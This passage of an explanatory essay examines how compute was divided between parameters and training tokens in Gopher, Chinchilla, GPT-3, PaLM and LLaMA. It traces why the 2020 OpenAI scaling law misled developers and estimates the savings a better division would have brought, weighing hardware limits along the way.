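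This method compares two loss formulas fitted to different sets of training runs, so some of the difference may not come from how the budget was divided. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming DeepMind's formula is correct and using the 2020 law only to choose N and D. They get a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model's budget in 2023. Repeating their calculation with the corrected constants gives about 2.3.

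The estimated saving depends on the baseline. At Gopher's compute, the formula from Gundlach and colleagues gives a saving of about 13 times over a laboratory that followed the 2020 law exactly, which in their version meant about 720 billion parameters and 115 billion tokens. DeepMind divided Gopher's compute much more evenly between parameters and tokens. Gundlach and colleagues also say it is unclear which recipe many developers were using, so a large part of the theoretical saving was not available in practice.

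Halving Gopher's compute would have been useful, but AI developers were used to gains of that size. Ho and colleagues estimate that better training methods halved the compute needed for a given loss about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that pace, the saving on Gopher equals about eight months of ordinary progress, and the fourfold saving from the published constants equals less than a year and a half. The compute that developers put into training also doubled roughly every six months over the same years, so DeepMind could have made up the difference by waiting half a year and using more compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, all the improvements from 2012 to 2023 multiply to a gain of about 3,360 times. The switch to the transformer, the type of network behind all the models discussed here, accounts for a factor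 of 352, and the better division for a factor of 3.7.

Andy Jones had worried about a hundredfold jump. The better division, applied only to compute already used, would have corrected an inefficiency much closer in size to those found in every field.

### How far to trust the sums

These estimates extrapolate the formula to about 190 times the compute of DeepMind's largest equal-compute runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) tested how uncertain such extrapolations can be. They fitted the formula in the usual way to four published sets of training runs, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in each set, estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146 between equally good fits.

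Errors in the fitted constants probably don't invalidate the claimed twofold saving, because it is a ratio between two predictions made with the same constants and at similar scales. If the constants make large models in general look too good or too bad, much of that error affects both Gopher and the model that would match it with less compute, so it cancels. Errors in the size of the parameter term relative to the data term don't cancel, because that ratio determines how undertrained Gopher looks.

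Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and some with losses up to 70 per cent higher than other runs on similar compute budgets. Including them raises the exponent for text to 0.452 and the floor to 1.89, and lowers the saving for Gopher to a factor of about 1.4. However, that fit is very uncertain. One of its constants changes from 2085.43 to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650. The five runs could equally mean that the saving was larger. They did far worse than the formula predicts, so the formula may underestimate the loss of any severely undertrained model. Gopher had about one token per parameter. If its true loss was higher than the formula gives, a model trained with less compute could have matched it, and the real saving was more than a factor of two.

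The only direct check at full scale comes from The Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, on which Hoffmann and colleagues measured both models. On The Pile's web pages, Gopher's loss was 0.691 bits per byte and Chinchilla's was 0.667. DeepMind's web text had about four bytes per token, so the gap is roughly 0.07 nats per token. The gap predicted from the published constants is 0.057, and from the corrected ones only 0.026.

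This supports the published constants less than it first appears to, because the formula contains only N and D, while the real Chinchilla also had a better optimiser, more precisely stored parameters and training data that was more likely to include the test text. Those differences should make the measured gap larger than the division alone would produce, by an unknown amount. The check is compatible with a twofold saving plus some contribution from those differences, and also with a threefold or fourfold saving. It is hard to reconcile with a saving much below twofold.

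The compute needed to reach a given loss also depends on how far that loss lies above the floor. The floor is the constant that the data determine least directly, since no run gets near it. Gundlach and colleagues list estimates from several groups that run from 1.68 to 2.01. Some of that spread arises because some texts are more predictable than others, which is another reason to be careful with GPT-3. OpenAI trained it on its own mixture of text, split into tokens from a different list. Applying constants from DeepMind's data to GPT-3 assumes that the trade-off between model size and amount of text is much the same on both. DeepMind's tests on web pages and computer code suggest that the exponents carry over fairly well, but they don't show whether the other constants do.

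By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's division improved the loss by 0.026 nats, about 1.3 per cent, and Chinchilla beat Gopher by several points on most tests. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a forum post from May 2022, points out that nobody knows how loss translates into practical performance. The post was mainly about the floor in DeepMind's formula, the level at which loss flattens out. The 2020 law had no floor, so it let the loss fall towards zero for ever. A reader replied with evidence from earlier work on other kinds of data, in which models kept getting better at practical tasks after further training, even as their loss levelled off near the floor.

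Stating the benefit as a saving in compute avoids some of this difficulty, because it compares two models with the same loss. But Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and still did worse on a few tests, so a 47-billion-parameter model that matched Gopher's loss would presumably be better than Gopher at some things and worse at others.

The evidence suggests that the better division would have cut Gopher's training compute by a factor of 1.5 to 4, with two the best-supported estimate. The saving for GPT-3 would probably have been a little smaller.

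### Why DeepMind could not just finish Gopher

If Gopher had seen too little text, the obvious remedy was to train it on more. DeepMind already had the trained model and had not used about seven eighths of its text collection. If further training could have added the missing performance with little extra compute, Gopher's existing weights (the values of its parameters) could have been the starting point for a stronger model, and so could those of GPT-3 and every other large undertrained model.

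In Hoffmann and colleagues' main table, a compute-optimal model of Gopher's size needs 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 5.9 trillion tokens. That is 17.2 times the compute DeepMind had used to train Gopher, and two and a half times all the text it had collected. The corrected formula gives similar figures, about 16 times Gopher's compute and 4.8 trillion tokens. Continuing to train Gopher instead of starting from scratch would therefore save only about 6 per cent of the compute needed for a compute-optimal 280-billion-parameter model.

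Someone with 17 times Gopher's training compute would not have to use it to finish Gopher. By the same table, a compute-optimal model with 175 billion parameters takes 6.7 times Gopher's compute. Two of those could be trained from scratch, perhaps on different languages or on computer code, with almost four times Gopher's compute left over. Finishing Gopher would make sense only if one larger model were worth more than several smaller ones. That may be true for some purposes, but the partly trained weights add almost no reason to do it.

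DeepMind could also have trained Gopher only until it matched Chinchilla, well short of the optimum. By the corrected formula, this would have taken about 540 billion tokens in all, 240 billion more than Gopher was trained on. The extra training would have used about 0.8 times Gopher's original training compute. Training Chinchilla from scratch used nearly 1.2 times that amount by the same 6ND count, so by this estimate continuing with Gopher would have taken less compute. With the published constants, the extra training comes to about 1.5 times Gopher's original compute, which is more than Chinchilla used.

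The formula probably overestimates how well this plan would have worked. It describes runs whose learning rate falls on a schedule fitted to the full length of the run, and Gopher's had already fallen as planned by the end of its 300 billion tokens. DeepMind would have had to raise the rate again or continue with very small updates, and models trained on a poor schedule do not always recover when the schedule improves. Gopher's parameters were also stored in the low-precision format that had left some of them stuck.

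Even if continuing to train Gopher had worked perfectly, matching Chinchilla's loss would have taken a total of 1.8 times Gopher's original training compute, compared with 1.2 times for Chinchilla. The better division could guide the next training run, but it could not recover the compute already used on too many parameters. DeepMind would also have been left with a model that needed four times as much compute to run as Chinchilla.

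## The 2020 scaling law: why the better division was missed

DeepMind was the first to publish the better division, in March 2022. Until then, the best-known guidance on dividing a computing budget was the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published in January 2020, and following it led to a worse division.

### What OpenAI measured in 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, mostly with the same recipe. Each run lasted 250,000 steps with 524,288 tokens per step (the batch size), or about 131 billion tokens in all. They recorded each model's loss throughout its one long run, converted the tokens seen so far into compute, and found which model size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. They did not train a separate run for each compute budget.

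They fitted the losses with a formula that has one term for size and one for training time:

L = (6.5 × 10^13/N)^0.077 + (2,100/S)^0.76

S is the number of training steps, adjusted for batch size. With fixed compute, a model 1 per cent bigger gets 1 per cent fewer steps. This lowers the size term by 0.077 per cent and raises the training term by 0.76 per cent, so the loss is lowest when the training term is about a tenth of the size term. The formula therefore implied that, at any compute budget, it was best to stop training when the loss was about 10 per cent above what the model would reach with unlimited training, and to put most of any extra compute into a bigger model.

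The 2020 scaling law gave a best model size N that grew as compute C to the power 0.73, so the number of training tokens D grew as C to the power 0.27. Most of the growth in tokens came from bigger batches, since the best number of steps hardly changed. Hoffmann and colleagues later summed up the advice as using 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens for ten times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "Big models may be more important than big data."

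Kaplan and colleagues had reason to think their 2020 formula would save compute. Researchers at the time usually trained a model until its loss was close to its limit, say within 2 per cent. By the formula, a model 2.7 times bigger, trained with 7.7 times fewer updates, would reach the same loss with 65 per cent less compute. Hoffmann and colleagues agreed that training a large model to its lowest possible loss is wasteful, but disagreed about how early to stop.

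Kaplan and colleagues also reported a contradiction in their own results. In separate experiments with limited text, they had measured how low the loss could go for a given amount of text. Their recipe added text so slowly that at some scale it predicted a lower loss than that much text allowed. They estimated that this would happen at about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and wrote that their laws must fail there or earlier. They described the point as "still many orders of magnitude away". Four months later OpenAI published GPT-3, which had used more than a third of that compute, and by the 6ND formula Megatron-Turing NLG reached it almost exactly. Kaplan and colleagues also guessed that this point might mark the best that any transformer could do with natural language, which gave anyone who believed it no reason to try more text.

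### What went wrong with the exponents

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the 2020 study's single learning-rate schedule, which was meant for 131 billion tokens and made shorter training look less effective than it was. At small computing budgets, the best model therefore seemed to be smaller and to need more text than it really did, which made the best model size appear to grow too fast as budgets rose. They also pointed out that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of their own had more than 500 million. They did not test whether a mismatched schedule changes the best division of computing between model size and text.

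Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, suggested a simpler cause. A language model begins with an embedding, a table that turns each token into the list of numbers the model works on. OpenAI's researchers left this table out of their parameter counts because the trends looked cleaner without it. The table holds most of a small model's parameters but only a tiny share of a large model's. By Pearce and Song's approximation, a model with 1 million parameters outside the table has about 5.7 million in total, and one with 1 billion outside it has 1.05 billion. A thousandfold increase in OpenAI's count is therefore only a 182-fold increase in total size, which makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it really does.

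To test this, they assumed DeepMind's loss formula was correct, used it to generate artificial training curves for 20 models across OpenAI's range of sizes, and measured the curves the way OpenAI had. With the corrected constants, the true exponent for model size is 0.51, but the measured one was 0.78. With DeepMind's own constants, the true exponent is 0.46 and the measured one was 0.74. Both measurements are close to OpenAI's 0.73. They also trained five real models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters, and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding. Switching from one run per model to DeepMind's practice of several run lengths, each with its own schedule, raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas DeepMind's explanation implies it should fall.

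The simulation shows that OpenAI's way of counting could have turned DeepMind's law into something like OpenAI's, but it can't rule out other errors. The real models were also tiny and read only 16 tokens at a time. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues ran a much larger test, with more than 900 training runs at roughly OpenAI's scale. They began with OpenAI's batch size, schedule and parameter count, and corrected them in turn on two collections of web text. The table gives the exponent for the best model size at each stage.

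| Settings | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to OpenAI's in 2020 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Last layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warm-up shortened as well | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Batch size and optimiser tuned instead, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting exponents are well above 0.73 because OpenAI's raw result was 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that using the same batch size for every model distorted the comparison, so they corrected the exponent to 0.73.

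The last layer of a language model multiplies the model's output by a table with a row for every token to score each token. In OpenAI's models this was the same table as the embedding, so leaving the embedding out of the parameter count also left out the work of multiplying by it. This is the same omission that Pearce and Song found. Among Porian and colleagues' models, it left out about 10 per cent of the compute for the largest and about 90 per cent for the smallest.

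Warm-up is the opening stretch of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. OpenAI used a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. For the smaller models, the best training run would have been about that long or shorter in total. These models had to train on extra tokens to get past the warm-up, so at low compute the best division seemed to need more text than it really did. Porian and colleagues fixed this by warming up each model for as many tokens as it had parameters.

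The batch size caused a similar problem. With half a million tokens in every step, a small model used up its compute after a few hundred steps, too few for it to learn well. Once the researchers chose the batch size and learning rate separately for each model size, the exponent fell to about one half, and the best model size they predicted for Chinchilla's compute was within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's actual size.

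They got that result with a learning rate that did not decay. Decay lowered the loss substantially, and more so as compute grew, but it barely changed the best division. So DeepMind was right to suspect OpenAI's schedule, but the warm-up at the start mattered more than the decay. DeepMind's own demonstration had varied only the decay.

Porian and colleagues have the best-supported explanation, because they reproduced both OpenAI's original figure and DeepMind's and showed the steps between them. How much each cause contributed to the error is less certain, since they made the corrections in only one order. They also tuned their settings at 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured the answer they were looking for, although they estimate that the effect is small. They report another possible cause from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, which found an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2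 and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same collection, and suspect that DeepSeek's larger runs went through it more than once.

At least one later account of the 2020 error is out of date. *Agentic Large Language Models* still attributes the error to extrapolating from early training instead of from converged runs, but DeepMind's compute-optimal runs had not converged either.

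The form of OpenAI's 2020 formula may be another reason the better division was missed. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted OpenAI's and DeepMind's formulas to runs that shared one ratio of tokens to parameters, then predicted runs at other ratios. On average, OpenAI's formula accounted for about half of the variation in loss and DeepMind's for 78 per cent. Part of the gap arose because, in some fits, the fitting program never moved two of the constants from their starting values.

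Every distortion that Porian and colleagues found shrinks as models grow. The last layer's share of the compute becomes negligible, a fixed warm-up becomes short compared with the run, and tuning matters less. OpenAI had measured small models, where these distortions were largest, and extrapolated to GPT-3, which used thousands of times more compute than most of the runs behind the law.

### Three hundred billion tokens

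Porian and colleagues write that the 2020 law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, but it can't have set their sizes directly. As Gundlach and colleagues interpret it, the law gives about 520 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens for GPT-3's compute. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 51 billion parameters and one trillion tokens for the same compute. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, so it differed from each by a factor of about three. Kaplan and colleagues had remarked that hardware constraints tend to lead researchers to train smaller models for longer than the law implies, which may explain part of GPT-3's departure from it.

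Other laboratories then trained on about 300 billion tokens or fewer. Google used only 168 billion for its dialogue model LaMDA, according to Hoffmann and colleagues. Megatron-Turing NLG used 2.7 times as much training compute as GPT-3. Even under the 2020 law, that increase called for about 30 per cent more tokens, but the model's developers used slightly fewer than GPT-3 had. They seem to have copied GPT-3's approach and scaled up only the model.

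Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, looked at 45 language models from January 2018 to August 2022 and found that the field as a whole had followed neither law. The trend lines show model size tripling each year and training tokens growing by a factor of 2.3. With the same growth in compute, the 2020 law would have multiplied size by 4.1 and tokens by 1.7 each year, and DeepMind's published formula would have multiplied them by 2.4 and 2.8. The 45 include many small research models, so the trends are weaker evidence about the few largest models, whose token counts had stopped growing.

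Nardo also explains that the error survived because people who believe a mistaken scaling law have no reason to run the experiments that would refute it. The 2020 law never recommended training on more than about 200 billion tokens, even at Megatron-Turing NLG's compute, so a laboratory that trusted it would have regarded a run on a trillion tokens as a waste of compute. Meanwhile, each new giant model did beat its predecessors on many tests, as the law predicted, and nobody could tell from those results that using the same compute differently would have worked better still.

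The error could be found without training a giant model. All the computing for Porian and colleagues' paper came to 3.03 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1 per cent of what was used to train GPT-3. They already knew the answer, and DeepMind needed larger runs than theirs, and then Chinchilla itself, to convince people. Even so, several companies could have paid for a similar check in 2020, but they had no reason to doubt the law.

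### Who knew before March 2022

DeepMind must have known about the better division for some months before it published, since it had to train its 400 small models and then Chinchilla. Nardo wrote in a comment that Google Brain, then a separate research group under the same parent company, had wasted $9 million of the roughly $12 million it spent training PaLM because DeepMind had not shared its results. Nardo gives no source for the claim about sharing, and the $9 million figure predates a correction to DeepMind's formula that roughly halves the estimated savings. Forecasters outside the laboratories were no better informed. Nardo quotes a 2021 projection by Sevilla and colleagues that tracked parameter counts, partly because of the 2020 law.

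OpenAI may have moved away from its own scaling law before DeepMind published. In September 2021, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions at an online meetup of about 250 people, mostly from LessWrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI*, a news article based on one attendee's summary, reports that Altman said GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would need far more compute. He reportedly added that many people would be surprised at how much stronger AI could become without more parameters. He also rejected the claim that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters, which the head of the chip company Cerebras had recently made to *WIRED*.

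If the compute goes into ordinary training, a model of the same size that takes far more compute has to train on many more tokens. The 2020 advice was the opposite, and with ten times GPT-3's compute it would have meant a model more than five times larger. But the evidence is thin, because nobody recorded the meetup and the attendee's summary was removed at the request of Altman, who had wanted a more private exchange. Altman also expected most of the progress to come from better data, better algorithms and finer tuning, and a company that sells access to its models has a separate reason to keep them small, because small models cost less to run. The remarks make it fairly likely that OpenAI planned to train its next model for longer, but they don't show that it had measured the best division or knew how much compute GPT-3 had wasted.

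## PaLM and LLaMA: whether the chips on hand could train the smaller model for longer

The savings calculated so far assume that a laboratory can freely shift compute from model size to training text. On a real machine this is harder than the formula C = 6ND suggests. Google made this point in the paper introducing PaLM, its largest model, in April 2022, about a week after DeepMind published its result.

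Google trained PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter. That comes to 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP, about five times Gopher's total and eight times GPT-3's. Lennart Heim, who estimates the compute behind large AI models, cites Google's paper as saying that the run used 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 chips for 336 hours. The run lasted 64 days, including downtime and repeated steps.

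Google's researchers gave practical reasons why they could not simply copy Chinchilla. To use the same compute, a smaller model must train on more tokens, so Google would have needed either a longer run on fewer chips or much larger batches. Text was also limited. Parts of PaLM's collection, which *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023) lists as filtered web pages, books, Wikipedia, news, computer code and social media conversations, had begun to repeat after 780 billion tokens, where Google stopped training.

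### The PaLM that Google could have trained

The blogger nostalgebraist used DeepMind's published loss formula to work out how Google should have divided PaLM's compute, and arrived at about 63 billion parameters and 6.7 trillion tokens. Those constants had the faults that Epoch AI later found. The corrected ones give a larger model that needs much less text:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, corrected constants |
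|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM as Google trained it | 540 billion | 0.78 trillion | 2.53 × 10^24 | 1.950 |
| nostalgebraist's balanced PaLM | 63 billion | 6.7 trillion | 2.53 × 10^24 | 1.944 |
| Balanced PaLM, corrected constants | 154 billion | 2.7 trillion | 2.53 × 10^24 | 1.938 |
| Cheapest match for PaLM, corrected constants | 117 billion | 2.1 trillion | 1.46 × 10^24 | 1.950 |

A balanced PaLM would therefore have needed about 3.5 times as much text as Google used, compared with more than eight times in nostalgebraist's version. The improvement would also have been smaller than it looked in 2022. Balancing PaLM lowers its predicted loss by 0.012 nats, about half of Chinchilla's gain over Gopher by the same formula.

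The estimated cost of the mistake also needs revising. Nardo estimated that $9 million of $12 million was wasted because Google could have matched PaLM's loss with a quarter of the compute. But the calculation uses 585 billion training tokens for PaLM instead of 780 billion, which makes the model look more undertrained than it was. The smaller figure is exactly three quarters of the larger one, a common conversion from tokens to words, so the dataset Nardo used probably counted words.

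Entering 780 billion tokens but keeping Nardo's constants only lowers the estimated waste from 75 to 72 per cent. Correcting the constants as well lowers it to 42 per cent. Matching PaLM would then have taken at least 1.46 × 10^24 FLOP, so Google could have saved roughly $5 million of the $12 million it spent on compute.

Google later tested part of this idea by extending the training of its 62-billion-parameter PaLM, which was almost the size that nostalgebraist recommended. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Meta's AI researchers, reports the scores. On MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, the extra training raised the model's score from 53.7 to 62.8 per cent, compared with 69.3 for the full PaLM. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, its score rose from 15.9 to 23.7, compared with 26.2 for the full model. On both tests, the extra training closed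 more than half the gap with the full model, which is nearly nine times as large. Scores on four common-sense tests hardly changed, and one fell by a point.

Later in 2022, Google researchers got more from PaLM by briefly continuing its training while also making the model fill in missing passages. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) estimates the saving at 4.4 million TPU v4 hours, about half of the 8.4 million chip-hours in Google's hardware figures. The researchers measured this on practical tasks, not loss, so it isn't exactly comparable with the 42 per cent. Still, this second, unrelated change gave a gain of about the same size with hardly any new text or compute.

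### Why training steps have to wait for one another

In each training step, the chips split up a batch of text, compute adjustments to the same parameters, and combine them. The next step starts from the adjusted parameters, so it can't begin until the current one finishes. A thousand steps therefore take a thousand times as long as one, and a laboratory can't run them at the same time by adding chips.

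Parameters are much easier to spread across chips. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying a large table of parameters by a list of numbers, and several chips can each hold a slice of the table and do their share at the same time. A bigger model can therefore make use of more chips within a single step.

If B is the batch size in tokens, one step takes about 6 × N × B operations and the run has D/B steps. The total is about 6ND operations whatever the batch size, but the batch size still affects how long the run takes. If Google had trained nostalgebraist's 63-billion-parameter version of PaLM with PaLM's original batch size, each step would have needed 8.6 times less arithmetic, and there would have been 8.6 times as many steps. With so little work per step spread over 6,144 chips, the chips would have spent much of their time exchanging results. Google could have used fewer chips and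 waited longer, or enlarged the batches until all the chips were busy again.

A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of how to adjust the parameters, but past a certain size the extra text improves the estimate very little. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) called this threshold the critical batch size and found values from 20 examples for a simple image model to over 10 million for the hardest task. The threshold also varied during a training run. Researchers in 2022 therefore knew the limit existed but had little evidence of where it lay for a model like a balanced PaLM.

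Later work suggests batch size was less of an obstacle than it seemed. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on C4. They defined the critical batch size as the one at which a run needs 20 per cent more text than it would with small batches. This size grew when they trained the same model on more tokens, but barely changed when they trained a bigger model on the same number of tokens. A long run on a small model can therefore use bigger batches than a short run on a large one, as a balanced PaLM would need to.

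*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives a formula based on this work, with both quantities in tokens:

critical batch size ≈ 22.91 × D^0.47

For PaLM's 780 billion tokens, the formula gives 8.9 million tokens per step and about 88,000 steps. For the balanced PaLM's 2.7 trillion tokens, it gives 16 million tokens per step and 170,000 steps. The balanced run would have about twice as many steps, each with about half the arithmetic, so the same chips would have to complete each step in half the time to finish the run as quickly. For nostalgebraist's version, the factor is about three rather than two. These estimates extrapolate the formula a long way, since Zhang, Morwani and colleagues' largest model had less than a hundredth of the balanced PaLM's parameters.

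DeepMind instead halved the batch size for Chinchilla. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, Gopher's batches began at 3 million tokens and doubled to 6 million midway, while Chinchilla's began at 1.5 million and doubled to 3 million. With 4.7 times the text and half the batch size, Chinchilla took about nine times as many steps as Gopher, each with an eighth of the arithmetic. DeepMind completed this training, so the extra steps didn't rule out a better division of computation between model size and training text at Gopher's scale.

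### How many days it would have taken

After PaLM, Google engineers measured how fast TPU v4 chips could train smaller models. *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* reports runs of models with 18 to 101 billion parameters on 64 to 2,048 chips. They matched each model to its number of chips so that training on the amount of text DeepMind recommended would take about 50 days. The chips reached 44 to 50 per cent of their theoretical top speed, similar to PaLM's 46 per cent on 6,144 chips. The engineers used artificial text and did not train any of the models to the end.

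At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest of these models needs about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly half of PaLM's compute. A set of 2,048 chips would have done that much in 50 days. At the same speed, they would take about 60 days to train the 117-billion-parameter model that matches PaLM's loss, roughly as long as PaLM took with up to three times as many chips.

That assumes nothing breaks. Averaged over all its chip-hours, including interruptions, PaLM ran at about 60 per cent of the speed in Google's test. If training the smaller model had been slowed as much, it would have taken about 100 days on 2,048 chips. The full balanced PaLM, with 154 billion parameters and 2.7 trillion tokens, would have taken 100 to 170 days on those chips. To finish it sooner, Google would have needed more chips than its engineers tested with models of this kind, and probably larger batches.

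Long runs have other drawbacks. Meta published a model the size of GPT-3 in May 2022, and *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes the problems in training it. Over two months, the team had to restart training by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures, and replaced more than 100 machines. The loss also rose sharply several times, and the researchers had to go back to an earlier saved copy and lower the learning rate. A run that lasts three times as long will have more of these problems. It also keeps the chips from other work while the field advances.

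Google's reasons had some weight, but they applied mainly to using the whole of PaLM's budget on a better model. Google's machine could have trained a model as good as PaLM in two to three months on a third of the chips. But Google didn't have enough text to do this without repeating what it had or gathering more.

### LLaMA, a smaller model with more text

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Touvron and colleagues cite DeepMind's result as their inspiration, but they trained the smaller models for much longer than was compute-optimal under that result. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the optimum was about 140 billion tokens, but Meta used a trillion because it wanted good models that take little compute to run.

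The table gives the compute, calculated with the 6ND formula, and the chip time that Touvron and colleagues report, with OPT for comparison. Meta trained all of these models on Nvidia A100 chips.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute relative to GPT-3 | A100 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 0.13 | 82,432 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 0.25 | 135,168 |
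| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.87 | 530,432 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.74 | 1,022,362 |
| OPT-175B | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.00 | 809,472 |

Training the LLaMA models did not require unusual equipment. LLaMA-65B took about 21 days on 2,048 chips, and LLaMA-13B used chip-hours equal to less than three days on the same machine. Every model was trained in batches of 4 million tokens, so the largest took 350,000 steps.

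Touvron and colleagues took GPT-3's and PaLM's scores from other papers. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | GPT-3 (175B) | LLaMA-13B | PaLM (540B) | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9 | 46.9 | 69.3 | 63.4 |
| Natural Questions | 29.9 | 31.9 | 39.6 | 39.9 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 60.5 | 78.1 | 88.0 | 85.3 |
| PIQA | 81.0 | 80.1 | 82.3 | 82.8 |
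| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 79.2 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 70.2 | 73.0 | 81.1 | 77.0 |
| ARC, easy (school science) | 68.8 | 74.8 | 76.6 | 78.9 |
| ARC, challenge | 51.4 | 52.7 | 53.0 | 56.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 57.6 | 56.4 | 53.4 | 60.2 |
| RACE, middle school | 58.4 | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.9 |
| RACE, high school | 45.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on nine of the eleven tests with about a quarter of the training compute. It took 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP to train, while GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23, according to Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. Most of the margins are one to six points. The largest, on BoolQ, is the least trustworthy, because Zhang, Roller and colleagues found that GPT-3 and OPT scored about as well on that test as a program that always gives the more common answer.

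The larger comparison is just as striking. LLaMA-65B outscored PaLM on seven of the eleven tests with 22 per cent of its compute.

### How much of this came from the better division

According to DeepMind's formula, the division of compute between model size and training text does not explain LLaMA-13B's success. With the corrected constants, the formula predicts a loss of 2.049 for LLaMA-13B and 2.009 for GPT-3, so GPT-3 should be the better model. The published constants also put GPT-3 slightly ahead. The best division would have cut GPT-3's compute by only a factor of 1.6, but LLaMA-13B used a quarter of GPT-3's compute. If the tests fairly measure what the models can do, something else must account for the remaining factor of about 2.5.

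The design of the network is one possible explanation. LLaMA uses a simpler method than GPT-3 to keep the numbers passed between layers in a sensible range, a different non-linear function inside each layer, and a different way of marking each token's position. Other researchers published these methods in 2019, 2020 and 2021 respectively, so OpenAI could not have used all of them in GPT-3. Touvron and colleagues don't measure how much each one contributed.

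The training text probably mattered more, though the evidence is indirect. Two thirds of LLaMA's text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Meta removed duplicate lines, filtered out poor writing, and trained a small classifier to keep only pages resembling those that Wikipedia cites. The team attributed LLaMA-65B's weaker MMLU score to having too few books and academic papers, 177 gigabytes compared with up to 2 terabytes for its rivals. Zhang, Roller and colleagues, who had not worked on PaLM, likewise guessed that it performed well mainly because its text was better and more varied.

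LLaMA-65B and Chinchilla together give a rough measure of these other factors. They are almost the same size and were trained on the same number of tokens (1.4 trillion) with nearly the same compute, so how the compute was divided between model size and training tokens can't explain any difference between them. Yet LLaMA-65B scored 4 points lower on MMLU and 8 points higher on TriviaQA, gaps about as large as those between Chinchilla and Gopher. Comparing one pair of models from different laboratories is therefore a poor way to measure the effect of that division. But Meta reached roughly Chinchilla's level with its own software, other chips and entirely public text, so Chinchilla's quality did not depend on something peculiar to DeepMind.

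Some readers took LLaMA as proof that even DeepMind had underrated small models. *Chinchilla's Death*, a 2023 blog post, replotted LLaMA's loss curves against chip-hours. The small models improved fastest at first, then larger ones overtook them, but late in training the small ones seemed to improve faster and catch up again. If so, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with as much compute as a 70-billion-parameter model might outperform it.

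The plot understates the large models' performance. After using as many chip-hours as LLaMA-33B's full training took, LLaMA-65B was only about halfway through its own schedule. Its learning rate was still high, which makes a model look worse than it is, as DeepMind's experiments had shown. By the end of its training, LLaMA-65B was ahead of LLaMA-33B on most tests.

The blog post is right that small models keep improving, but the returns shrink. By the corrected formula, doubling LLaMA-7B's training text would lower its loss by 0.019 nats, while doubling its parameters would take the same compute and lower it by 0.039. However long Meta trained LLaMA-7B, its predicted loss would never fall below about 2.00, and LLaMA-65B's is already 1.976.

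### What the chips of 2020 to 2022 could have done

LLaMA came out nearly three years after GPT-3, so its success doesn't by itself show that anyone could have built it earlier. Patterson and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 14.8 days on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips, each running at 24.6 trillion operations a second, about a fifth of its top speed. The A100 chips used to train LLaMA ran about six times faster.

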